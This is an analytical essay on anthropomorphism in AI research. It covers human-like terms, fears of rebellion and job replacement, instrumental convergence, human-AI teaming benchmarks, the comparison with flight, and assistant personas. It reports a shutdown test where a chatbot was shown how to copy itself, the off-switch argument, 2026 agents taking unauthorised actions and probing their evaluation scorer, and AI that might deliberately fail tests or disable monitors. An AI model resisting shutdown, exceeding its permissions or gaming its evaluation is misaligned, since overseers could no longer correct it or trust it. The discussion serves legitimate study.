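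Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions have become in computer science. They didn't count a list of human words. They took sentences that mention a system, network or model, hid the mention, and used a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. Their score is

A = log (P_human / P_non-human),

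where P_human is the combined probability of "he" and "she" and P_non-human is the probability of "it". In "___ refused to answer the question", a human pronoun is quite likely. In "We trained ___ on eight processors", it is not. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if at least one such sentence has a score above zero.

Among 158,847 computer science abstracts, the share with at least one sentence containing a human-like description rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among abstracts about large language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. In an older collection of papers on language processing, covering 2007 to 2022, it rose from 5 to 11 per cent. Because one sentence is enough to qualify an abstract, longer abstracts would raise the share even if researchers wrote no differently. The measure also can't determine whether a description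 is wrong, but it does show that human-like descriptions are common in scientific writing as well as in advertising.

Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind the words. When a language model fluently produces false statements, researchers say that it hallucinates. A person who hallucinates has temporarily stopped perceiving the world correctly. But a language model produces both true and false statements by predicting text, so the word suggests a malfunction where there may be none. Ibrahim and Cheng also claim that people call an output a hallucination because it isn't useful, rather than because it is incorrect. This goes too far, because the fake cases in the Wyoming lawsuit would still have been fake if they had helped to win it.

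### Does a human manner change what users believe?

Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested whether human-like presentation affects people's trust in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), one of the studies that Ibrahim and Cheng cite. They recruited 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 for an online experiment with a simulated language model. Some participants only read the model's answers, while others also heard a voice speak them. The model referred to itself either as "I" or as "the system".

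Participants who heard the voice attributed more human qualities to the program and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" had a much less consistent effect, raising ratings of accuracy and lowering ratings of risk in only one of the contexts tested. Changing the pronoun is a cleaner test of human-likeness than adding a voice, however, because hearing an answer while reading it may simply make it easier to follow.

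An experiment with more than two thousand participants can detect quite small differences, so a statistically reliable difference may still be small. Ratings also measure reliance only indirectly, since someone may call an answer accurate and still check it before taking a medicine. To measure reliance directly, researchers would have to give participants some wrong answers and record how often they acted on them.

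### The case for human words

Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to ban human terms. They say these terms make complicated systems easier to think about and have inspired useful techniques, such as asking a model to work through a problem step by step. Human terms also help people outside the field take part in policy discussions. For example, a minister can ask what should happen when a program gives false medical advice, but could do little with a report about G0034.

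Human terms can also be more useful than technical ones for predicting behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer can anticipate its moves by assuming that it wants to win and will take an unprotected queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and defended it on the grounds that it works. A complete description of the program's calculations would be more accurate, but no player could use it in time. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge a further reason to expect human terms to work for language models. These models learn from human-written text, so their output often follows human patterns.

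Even the proposed replacements tend to be human metaphors. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend the idea, from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, that a language model plays roles. Role-play is also something people do, but describing a model's deceptive statements as role-play leads to a different prediction than calling the model dishonest. A model that is playing a part may stop deceiving when the context changes, whereas a dishonest person would be expected to lie in other contexts too. Researchers can check which prediction is right by changing the context.

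The same check works for "sycophancy", the usual word for a model's tendency to agree with its users too readily. Readers who see the word will correctly expect a model to often endorse a user's mistaken opinion. They may also expect the model to want something in return, and to stop flattering a user who has nothing to offer. That second expectation comes from experience with people and needs separate evidence before it is applied to a model.

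## Fears of rebellion and of replacement

People who expect a flattering language model to want something in return may reason the same way about more capable machines. They expect a machine as clever as a person to want what a person in its position would want, such as freedom or power, so they fear it will rebel. An office worker may have the more ordinary fear that her employer will stop paying her to do her job once a machine can do it.

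Critics blame the human standard for fears that AI will rebel against people or replace them. Their case is stronger for rebellion than for replacement, because a machine can take someone's job without resembling that person. Even so, the main arguments that AI could be dangerous don't assume it has human motives.

### Human ambition in a machine

Hayes and Ford dealt with the fear of rebellion in a footnote. Several AI pioneers had supposed that anyone who could build a human intelligence could then make it superhuman by adding a better processor and more memory. Hayes and Ford called this the HAL vision, after the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They suspected that people who worried about such a machine credited it with "superhuman political ambition" and human moral weaknesses as well as intelligence. Building such a machine might be unwise, they wrote,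 but even the imitation game does not require one, because a program can talk convincingly about ambition without having any.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same diagnosis in an answer quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), where he said such predictions project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued the point more fully in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker thinks fearing robot conquest makes about as much sense as worrying that jets, having outflown eagles, will start seizing cattle. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human goals come partly from natural selection, a competitive process that put reasoning and a taste for dominating rivals into the same brain, but he argues that engineers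 needn't combine the two.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument a year later in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but neither creates a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

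The example of elephants refutes the claim that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate, but it is a poor guide to what any particular AI system will do. Language models also complicate the point about evolution, because much of the human writing they learn from is about people trying to stay alive.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes how easily a human motive entered the discussion of one chatbot test. Researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that the company had dropped this aim and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded that "They want to survive like we do." A simpler explanation, given the instructions,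 is that a shutdown would have defeated the chatbot's only assigned goal. When the magazine's writer asked Hinton whether he thought that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had a survival instinct, he replied with an argument about subgoals that does not depend on any comparison to people.

### Why a chess robot might resist

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early version of this argument. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without being programmed to, because a robot that is switched off wins no games and one with more computing power is likely to win more. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", by which he means only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts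 them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the reasoning into two claims in 2012. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The second, which he named instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goal and gathering resources, help to achieve many different final goals. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. It resists being destroyed or given a different goal because it predicts that either would result in fewer paperclips.

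Pinker says that goals are separate from intelligence, which is close to Bostrom's first claim. He infers that a clever machine need not want to conquer anyone. That is correct, but if Bostrom's other claim is right, the machine might still try to conquer people because they could get in the way of some other goal.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, reduced the argument to a toy problem during an online debate with LeCun and Zador about their article. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the probability of a switch-off is *p*. The robot's expected score is then

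1 − p if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it disables her.

The second number is larger whenever *p* is above zero, so a robot that maximises its score presses the button, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

LeCun answered that people would have to be remarkably stupid to build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. His remedy works in the toy problem if the designers subtract a penalty *c*, larger than *p*, for disabling the person, because the robot then does better to leave her alone. But the penalty covers only the action the designers thought of, so the robot might still lock the kitchen door behind it. Zador suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field and leave people unharmed. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

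The two sides also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took the same episode as proof that a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Each has a point, but Facebook's engineers could change the objective because their software had no way to stop them. Bostrom's argument is about systems that would have both the ability to prevent such a change and a reason to do so.

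Omohundro claimed too much when he wrote that these drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". His reasoning applies to a system that compares possible futures by how well they serve a lasting goal and can act on the comparison. A translation program that processes one document and stops doesn't fit this description. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, come closer. Agents took unauthorised actions in several incidents in 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents in one attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

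That apparent motive fits the more general part of Omohundro's argument, that a system can do harm in pursuit of a narrow aim that nobody would have thought dangerous. It is not a survival instinct, and it is very different from political ambition. Pinker reassured readers in 2018 that no program had moved towards taking over its laboratory or enslaving its programmers. The part about enslavement is still true, but his statement is less reassuring now than it was then.

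### The opposite mistake

Some of the people who fear AI most do not attribute the danger to humanlike motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. "Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism", a page of the book's online material, dismisses the idea that AI systems will take revenge for unpaid work, because a machine can be intelligent without the brain circuits that make people vengeful. It also warns against "mechanomorphism", the habit of thinking about AI as a mere machine. That habit might lead someone to expect an AI system to follow an instruction blindly to a disastrous end, like a runaway lawnmower.

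The distinction answers another of Pinker's arguments, about stories in which a machine misinterprets its instructions, for example by flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these stories self-refuting, since the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet too stupid to understand a request. If Anyone Builds It agrees that a capable system would know what its operators meant. The worry is that it wouldn't care. Pinker can't easily deny this, because wanting to do what someone meant is itself a goal, and he holds that goals don't come with intelligence.

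Pinker has better replies elsewhere. People would presumably test a system before giving it control of anything important, though this safeguard depends on engineers being careful and on the system behaving in the test as it will later. Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that a machine improving itself would need chip factories, energy and materials from around the world. The need for factories would slow the machine down and give people time to notice, whatever its goals were.

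Garry Kasparov's experience shows how the mere-machine view can go wrong. In 1989 he said that a machine would never beat him because it lacked intuition and imagination. In February 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn for a long-term advantage, a move that Kasparov thought no computer would make and called "wonderful and extremely human". Deep Blue had found it by search, with no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself. A human player who suddenly lost that passion and that wish would probably play much worse. A machine's lack of real wants is therefore a weak reason to expect it to give up easily.

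In *Outing Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of *Alleys of Your Mind*, the design theorist Benjamin Bratton (2015) connects this problem to the human standard. He distinguishes artificial stupidity from artificial idiocy. Artificial stupidity is the deliberate weakening of a program so that people enjoy using it, as when a chess app lets its owner win. In artificial idiocy, a program carries out its task successfully but to a catastrophic extreme, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does. Bratton thinks the real nightmare may be a machine to which people are irrelevant, which he considers worse than one that sees them as an enemy.

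Bratton argues that if people recognise AI by its human qualities, they will overlook dangers that don't involve those qualities. A hostile system could fail Turing tests on purpose, since it would gain nothing by revealing itself. Bratton offers no evidence that anyone has missed a danger this way, and a system that deceives its testers must attend closely to them. His advice is still sound, because a laboratory that looks for signs of anger in its agents is unlikely to learn whether they would disable a monitoring program that slows them down.

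### The Turing trap

"The Turing Trap" (2022), an essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, makes the best-known argument that the human standard harms workers. It argues that machines that match what people can do will tend to be substitutes for them, and that workers with good substitutes have less bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. It also argues that machines that help people do new things would create more value than copies of people would. If all this is true, researchers who aim at human-like AI are working towards a world with less wealth than it could have, and most of that wealth will go to the owners of the machines.

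Human-level systems can replace people whether or not they are human-like. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), which sorts technologies by whether they displace, enhance or replace human mental work, compares the alarm clock with the knocker-upper, who earned a living by waking other people for their shifts. The clock was a substitute because it got people out of bed, even though it did not tap on their windows. Giving up imitation as a research goal would therefore do little to protect someone whose employer cares only about the result.

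To illustrate the claim about bargaining power, suppose a clerk's work is worth $30 an hour to her employer, and a machine can do all of it equally well for $10. The employer has no financial reason to pay her more than $10. If the machine does only half the work and leaves her free to serve twice as many customers, the employer may have reason to pay her more than before. Whether she gets a raise depends on how many other people could do the remaining half.

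The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson that automating one person's task can raise the value of another's work. A navigation app, for example, takes over the part of a taxi driver's job that once took years to learn. Drivers who spent those years lose an advantage, while newcomers who can drive but don't know the city can now earn a living. A policy that discouraged automation in general would therefore hurt some of the workers Brynjolfsson wants to help.

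The reply is a good objection to treating "automation" and "augmentation" as two kinds of machine. But workers benefit less if a system can also do the newcomers' part. A driverless taxi replaces both the experienced driver's knowledge and the newcomer's driving. In 2018 Pinker predicted that jobs would not disappear quickly, noting that self-driving cars were still not ready for city streets. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers on city streets without a driver.

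Hayes and Ford had made a cruder version of Brynjolfsson's point about value. They wrote that human intelligence is not in short supply and that "we already have well-proven ways of making more" people. They preferred machines that amplify thinking as hydraulic power amplifies muscles. A machine that only equals a person could still be very valuable, however, if it cost much less, worked all night and existed in a million copies. Brynjolfsson's premise is plausible over the long run, since much of what people now value, such as air travel, could not have been supplied by any number of extra workers. But it gives a particular firm little reason to pass up a cheap substitute for workers today.

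### How well do people and AI work together?

If machines should help people rather than replace them, it matters whether the two work well together. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, and creative tasks showed more promise.

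*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that help to explain why results vary so much. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that making a program more accurate can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when a complex program will fail. Suppose one program is right 90 per cent of the time and always fails on blurred images, while another is right 93 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably. A radiologist who knows to check the blurred images herself may do better with the first.

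Results also depend on how people use a program. In a study of creative work by Chen and Chan, non-experts who asked a language model for comments on their own drafts came closer to the quality of experts. Experts who let the model write the main text did worse because they stayed too close to its output. This fits Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's reply, since the same model narrowed the gap between two groups of workers. Woelfle and colleagues reported accuracies of 89 to 96 per cent when people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence, better than either alone. But a review by Schmutz and colleagues found that adding an AI teammate often reduces communication, coordination and trust. People tend to expect too much of it at first and are then disappointed.

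These studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the systems have improved a great deal since. That doesn't necessarily help the teams, because as a program gets better, a person finds it harder to add anything to its work, even if the two together do better than before. Kulveit and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic's 2026 Economic Index, in which software classified 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47 per cent in 2025. Those figures describe how people use a model but don't measure whether they did better work with it, and they can't include anyone who no longer has a job in which to use it.

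### Scoring people and machines together

Kulveit and colleagues think AI researchers share the blame for substitution. Researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline, and developers work towards whatever the benchmarks reward. Few benchmarks reward a system for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to users' expertise or helping them learn. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how much a system helps people reach a goal. Brynjolfsson and Andreas Haupt had already proposed something similar in 2025, which they called "centaur evaluations".

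Their proposed first benchmark would use real problems from open-source software projects. Developers would work alone or with an AI system, either in real time or by handing work back and forth, and the system would also work alone. The researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how long it took, and whether the code passed review. They would also check how often developers were right to accept or override the system's suggestions. Before and after the session, the developers would attempt separate problems without help, to show whether working with the system had improved their skills.

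The condition in which the system works alone is essential. If developers alone solve 40 problems out of 100, the system alone solves 70, and the two together solve 60, a company could truthfully advertise that its system makes developers 50 per cent more productive, although the developers are making the system's results worse. A benchmark needs to report both comparisons, because the improvement over unaided developers would hide this loss, and the shortfall against the system would hide any gain in the developers' skill.

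Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of systems on their own for quick screening, use AI simulations of human users while a product is under development, and bring in real participants before it is released or when researchers enter a new field. Simulated users are cheaper, but they probably underrepresent tiredness, bias and the variety of real people. Some real participants are much better than others at working with AI, so a benchmark that recruited only enthusiasts would overstate what everyone else could expect. Evaluators would therefore still have to choose which humans to use, though as members of the team rather than as the standard.

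The proposal would give buyers better information and reward abilities that current tests neglect, but its effect on jobs is more doubtful. Firms wanted cheaper labour long before AI benchmarks existed, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no direct evidence that different benchmarks would change what firms build. Their recommendation that researchers publish annotated records of people working with AI could even make it easier to replace workers, because a developer could use those records to train a system to do the person's share of the work.

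### Fears that don't need a human model

The fears that machines will resent their work, or seek power as ambitious people do, rest almost entirely on comparing machines with people. By contrast, engineers can test the claim that an agent may disable its off switch if that raises its expected score, and this claim doesn't depend on what the agent feels. A clerk can also still reasonably fear being replaced by a machine, whether or not it is like her, because her employer can compare the cost and quality of their work.

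Zador and LeCun also worry about what people will do with AI, a danger unrelated to machine motives. They expect armies to use it as a weapon. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher who took part in the debate with Russell, worried that a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

Fears about control and about work can also combine. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a steady shift towards substitutes for people could leave humanity disempowered. Workers can bargain and strike effectively because employers need them. If companies and governments came to need people's labour much less, people could lose much of their influence over both, even if no machine disobeyed an order.

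## Copying people as a method: flight, language models and the assistant character

Copying people can be a good way to build a machine even if resemblance to people is a poor measure of its success. A cook may learn to cook well by copying a famous restaurant's recipes, even if no customer compares her dishes with the originals. Hayes and Ford object to copying people as a method as well as a measure, and cite the history of artificial flight in support. Whitby also compares AI to flight.

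### The argument from flight

Hayes and Ford write that for centuries birds were the only example of flight, as people were the only example of thought when Turing was writing. Nobody knew how birds stayed up, so it made sense to copy as much of a bird as possible and find out which parts mattered. Inventors tried feathers, flapping wings and even beaks, in case the beak kept a bird steady. Leonardo drew flapping wings in his notebooks, and a textbook on aeroplane design still included them in 1911.

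According to Hayes and Ford, aviation advanced quickly once engineers stopped imitating birds and adopted functional goals, which state what a machine must do without reference to how an animal does it. The Wright brothers solved the problems of lift, stability, steering and power-to-weight ratio one at a time, using devices unlike anything on a bird, such as box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. Every aircraft would count as a failure if the goal were a machine that nobody could tell from a bird. Hayes and Ford conclude that AI researchers should stop trying to reproduce people and look for general principles of cognition instead.

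According to this argument, engineers should stop copying the natural example and stop judging their machines by how closely they resemble it. The history of flight supports the advice about judging much better than the advice about copying.

### What the Wrights took from birds

In 1889 the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal published a book whose title translates as *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. He made more than 2,000 flights in the five years before he died in a gliding accident in 1896. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* that these flights inspired the Wright brothers. He also recalls a passage in James Tobin's history of the brothers in which Wilbur concludes from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of their wing tips. The pilot of the brothers' aeroplane could bank it in a similar way by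 twisting its wings.

Brooks thinks control was what earlier inventors had lacked, since many of them already seemed to have enough lift and power. If he is right, the Wrights owed part of their decisive advance to watching birds, and Hayes and Ford are wrong to say that progress came from abandoning the imitation of nature. But the Wrights copied selectively. They wanted to know how a flying machine could roll, found an answer in birds, and ignored the feathers and flapping. They could tell whether the answer worked by whether the aeroplane turned, regardless of how much it looked like a bird.

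Whitby accepts that serious pioneers of flight studied birds in detail, but he attributes the Wright brothers' success to careful experiments and a better understanding of aerodynamics. Engineers still learn from birds. Brooks credits the continued study of flying animals for the winglets at the ends of modern jet wings.

Brooks also thinks aircraft have lost something by being so unlike birds. They need a lot of space, make a lot of noise, and can't take anyone up into a tall tree. "A little more bird would not be all bad," he writes. He argues similarly that AI should keep some human qualities, because people won't accept machines they can't understand. For example, a robot that looks after an old man at home has to follow him when he forgets a word and talks his way around it. The robot would need to know a great deal about people to do that, but it would not need to forget words itself,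 so Brooks's requirement is also a functional goal, although it concerns people.

### Is there an aerodynamics of thought?

The Wrights' successors could design machines very unlike birds because they had a theory of flight that applied to both. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ ρ v² S C,

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. If everything else stays the same, doubling the speed produces four times the lift, for a gull as well as for an airliner. According to Hayes and Ford, engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift efficiently, by experimenting with artificial flyers. Only then could anyone recognise a gull's wing as an example of it.

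Hayes and Ford argue that computer science provides a similar theory for cognition, since computational ideas apply to both nervous systems and electronic computers, just as aerodynamics applies to both feathers and metal. Two years later, Whitby thought that AI still needed a theory that explained intelligence without referring to people or machines. He found a few tentative attempts, which seemed to share the idea that anything intelligent must be able to form clear goals.

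Whitby's assessment is still the more accurate one. The theory of computation establishes what programs can and can't compute, and how many steps some problems require. But an engineer can't use it to calculate which of two designs will give better legal advice, as she can use the lift equation to calculate which of two wings will carry more. Developers of language models can forecast fairly well how far extra data and computing power will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities it will gain.

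The comparison with flight can still be useful without a theory of cognition. Hayes and Ford say that aerodynamics advanced quickly only after people had built artificial flyers to experiment on, so a theory of cognition might also come late. But their advice is harder to follow without one. An engineer who knows that flight requires lift, power and control can work on each, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. Brooks, who wrote before today's language models, guessed that AI still lacked at least a hundred things as important as control had been to flight. Engineers who don't know which functions they need have a good reason to copy a working example, and Hayes and Ford excuse the inventors with feathers and beaks for the same reason.

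### Learning to predict what people write

Language models are the strongest counterexample to the lesson that Hayes and Ford draw from flight. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, and this has produced more versatile programs than decades of attempts to build intelligence one function at a time.

The first stage of training is called pre-training. Software divides a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next,

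P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ).

The training software then looks up the token that the human writer used and gives the model a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this over trillions of tokens.

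*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how these models generate text. The system picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Predicting text well can require much more than knowing which words often occur together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model that has learned how to multiply can predict that the answer will be 9,716, while one that has learned only which digits are common will give those digits a low probability and receive a high penalty.

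The penalty is a much better specified measure of likeness than "like a human", because it applies to particular texts and has an exact scoring rule. Developers can use it to tell whether this year's model predicts better than last year's, but they don't have to judge the finished product by it. A customer who wants a contract translated cares whether the translation is right, not how closely the program's probabilities match how people write on the internet.

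Hayes and Ford allowed for copying people as a method when they wrote of methods for machine translation, "If it works, or seems plausible, try it." The success of language models contradicts their claim that imitation held engineers back but doesn't affect their objection to using indistinguishability from people as the test of success.

### Outplaying the players it copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a program that copies people can do better than the people it copies. They trained three small language models on lists of moves from games played on the website Lichess. They trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third on games by players rated up to 1500. They didn't teach the models the rules or show them a board. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games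 against the chess program Stockfish.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

A model can outplay the people it imitates. Suppose ten weak players face the same position. Four find the strong move, and the other six make six different mistakes. A model that imitates the group perfectly will play the strong move 40 per cent of the time. If it always plays its most probable move instead, it will play the strong move every time, although most of the players missed it.

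Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version. Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*. A perfect imitator of *k* players, each of whom supplies an equal share of the moves in every position, learns the average

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

Its expected score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. It can beat the best player only if someone changes its probabilities after training. The usual way is to lower the temperature, τ, a setting that makes the chance of each move proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/τ. In the example with ten players, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the strong move from 40 to about 73 per cent.

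The chess models played above the rating limits of their training data at a temperature of 0.001, where they almost always chose the most probable move, but not at a temperature of 1, where they imitated their sources most faithfully. Anyone who judged the models by their likeness to human players would therefore have chosen the worse setting. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The models probably played better because they avoided a few serious blunders.

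Voting removes only mistakes that the players don't share. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model did no better than its sources because stronger players resemble one another more. They found that, in positions that occurred often in the data, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. This is reasonable evidence, though it mostly covers openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. The researchers also warn that their experiment provides no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

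A larger and more varied group of sources can help in other ways. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a language model on text that simulated experts wrote about an invented world. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and made random errors about the rest. The model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer.

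Random errors make voting look better than it would be among real people, who often share the same misconceptions. If most people are wrong about a point of law, a vote will be wrong too. But lawyers write more about law than other people do, so the text on a legal question may contain mostly good answers even if the public is mistaken. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform both in this way only if

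E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where *r* is the quality of an expert's answer to a question and *g* is the probability that text on that question comes from that expert. In other words, the experts have to write more about the subjects they know better.

A model might also combine what different people know. If one writer knows where a composer was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model that has learned both facts may be able to answer a question that neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues think that such differences among sources explain how a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. In its range of knowledge, such a chatbot resembles the idealised human who combines the best abilities of many people.

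### Practice with a checker

A model can also learn without human examples if a program can check its answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Training rewards a method that leads to the right answer even if no person has ever used it.

Marks and colleagues cite a 2017 demonstration in which neural networks that began with random settings reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. Developers of language models usually begin with imitation instead, then add reinforcement learning, which they expanded substantially in 2025.

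Researchers disagree about how much new ability further training adds to a language model. Some developers think it mainly brings out what the model has already learned from people. For example, a model that has read both good and bad computer code can already write either, and further training teaches it to write good code more often. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that language models had trouble learning encryption schemes that were rare in their original training data. Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Both experiments are too narrow to settle how much of a leading model's skill is new.

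### A script needs a character

Abreu and colleagues stress that a language model learns to imitate a group of people rather than one person. Learning to imitate people does not by itself produce a helpful assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with technical data from a programming file, as though the request were a line in that file.

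Developers get answers from the model by presenting the conversation as a script with parts for a user and an assistant, and having the model write the assistant's lines. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this by putting fourteen sample conversations of an assistant being helpful before the user's first question. Developers now also use post-training, which adjusts the model to write the kind of assistant lines developers want.

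Shanahan and colleagues describe the result as role-play. The model continues the script with what someone fitting the assistant's description might say. They think this description lets people talk about an assistant's beliefs or intentions without assuming that the underlying model has any, much as readers can discuss what Hamlet wants without assuming that the printed play wants anything.

The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor usually decides on a character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may answer each question without having settled on an object, only keeping each answer consistent with the earlier ones. A user can check this by asking the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerating the reply, which will sometimes name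 a different object that also fits the answers. The model therefore behaves more like an improviser, with many possible characters at the start and fewer as the conversation continues.

The same test can help explain a false statement. In one of Shanahan and colleagues' examples, a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup says France are world champions. It will probably say so every time, because a well-informed person would have said so before that tournament. A model that is making something up tends to give a different answer each time.

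Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models that had only been pre-trained, and said it was unclear how well the account applied after reinforcement learning. They also noted that a chatbot could overcome its difficulty with twenty questions by recording the object in a hidden note. Many current assistants write notes before they answer, so the demonstration may no longer work on them. Calling an action role-play also does not make it harmless, because a program that plays a swindler and has access to a bank account can take real money from its victim.

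### A description with most of it missing

If an assistant is a character, someone has to decide what the character is like. Early developers wanted it to be "helpful, honest and harmless". A shy librarian and a cheerful paramedic could both fit that description, which also leaves open how a computer program should think about itself. In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers invented a new kind of character and left most of it undefined.

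In an online discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist suggests that developers chose nearly all the noticeable qualities of existing assistants early on, perhaps without much thought, or left gaps that the models filled in. The models drew partly on what people write about language models, including stories and warnings about dangerous AI. On this account, "helpful, honest and harmless" is another weakly specified target. An engineer can ask for details missing from a specification, but a language model fills them in with something plausible from its training text.

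This is an interpretation, not an experimental result, though there is some evidence for part of it. In a 2026 study that Marks and colleagues cite, Tice and colleagues found that the finished assistant behaved worse when they increased the share of descriptions of harmful AI behaviour in its pre-training text, and better when they increased the share of descriptions of good behaviour. But one commenter, evhub, who agreed with nearly everything else in the essay, doubted that discussing future problems with AI has a substantial effect. Tice and colleagues deliberately changed the mixture, so their result doesn't settle how much the ordinary amount of such writing matters.

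Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop a similar idea into the persona selection model. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They say that others suggested the idea earlier.

Some of the evidence comes from what assistants say about themselves. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised some employees that it would bring them snacks itself, dressed in a blue blazer and red tie. Developers are unlikely to have wanted that answer, so it probably came from text about people.

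Other behaviour doesn't look human. Models that could do advanced mathematics have given 9.11 as greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still trying to portray a person but lacks the ability to do it well, like a novelist who gives a scientist character the wrong boiling point for water. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because human-like answers count as support and strange answers count only as failures of execution. Better tests start with a prediction about how training will change a model.

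### A small change in training, a different character

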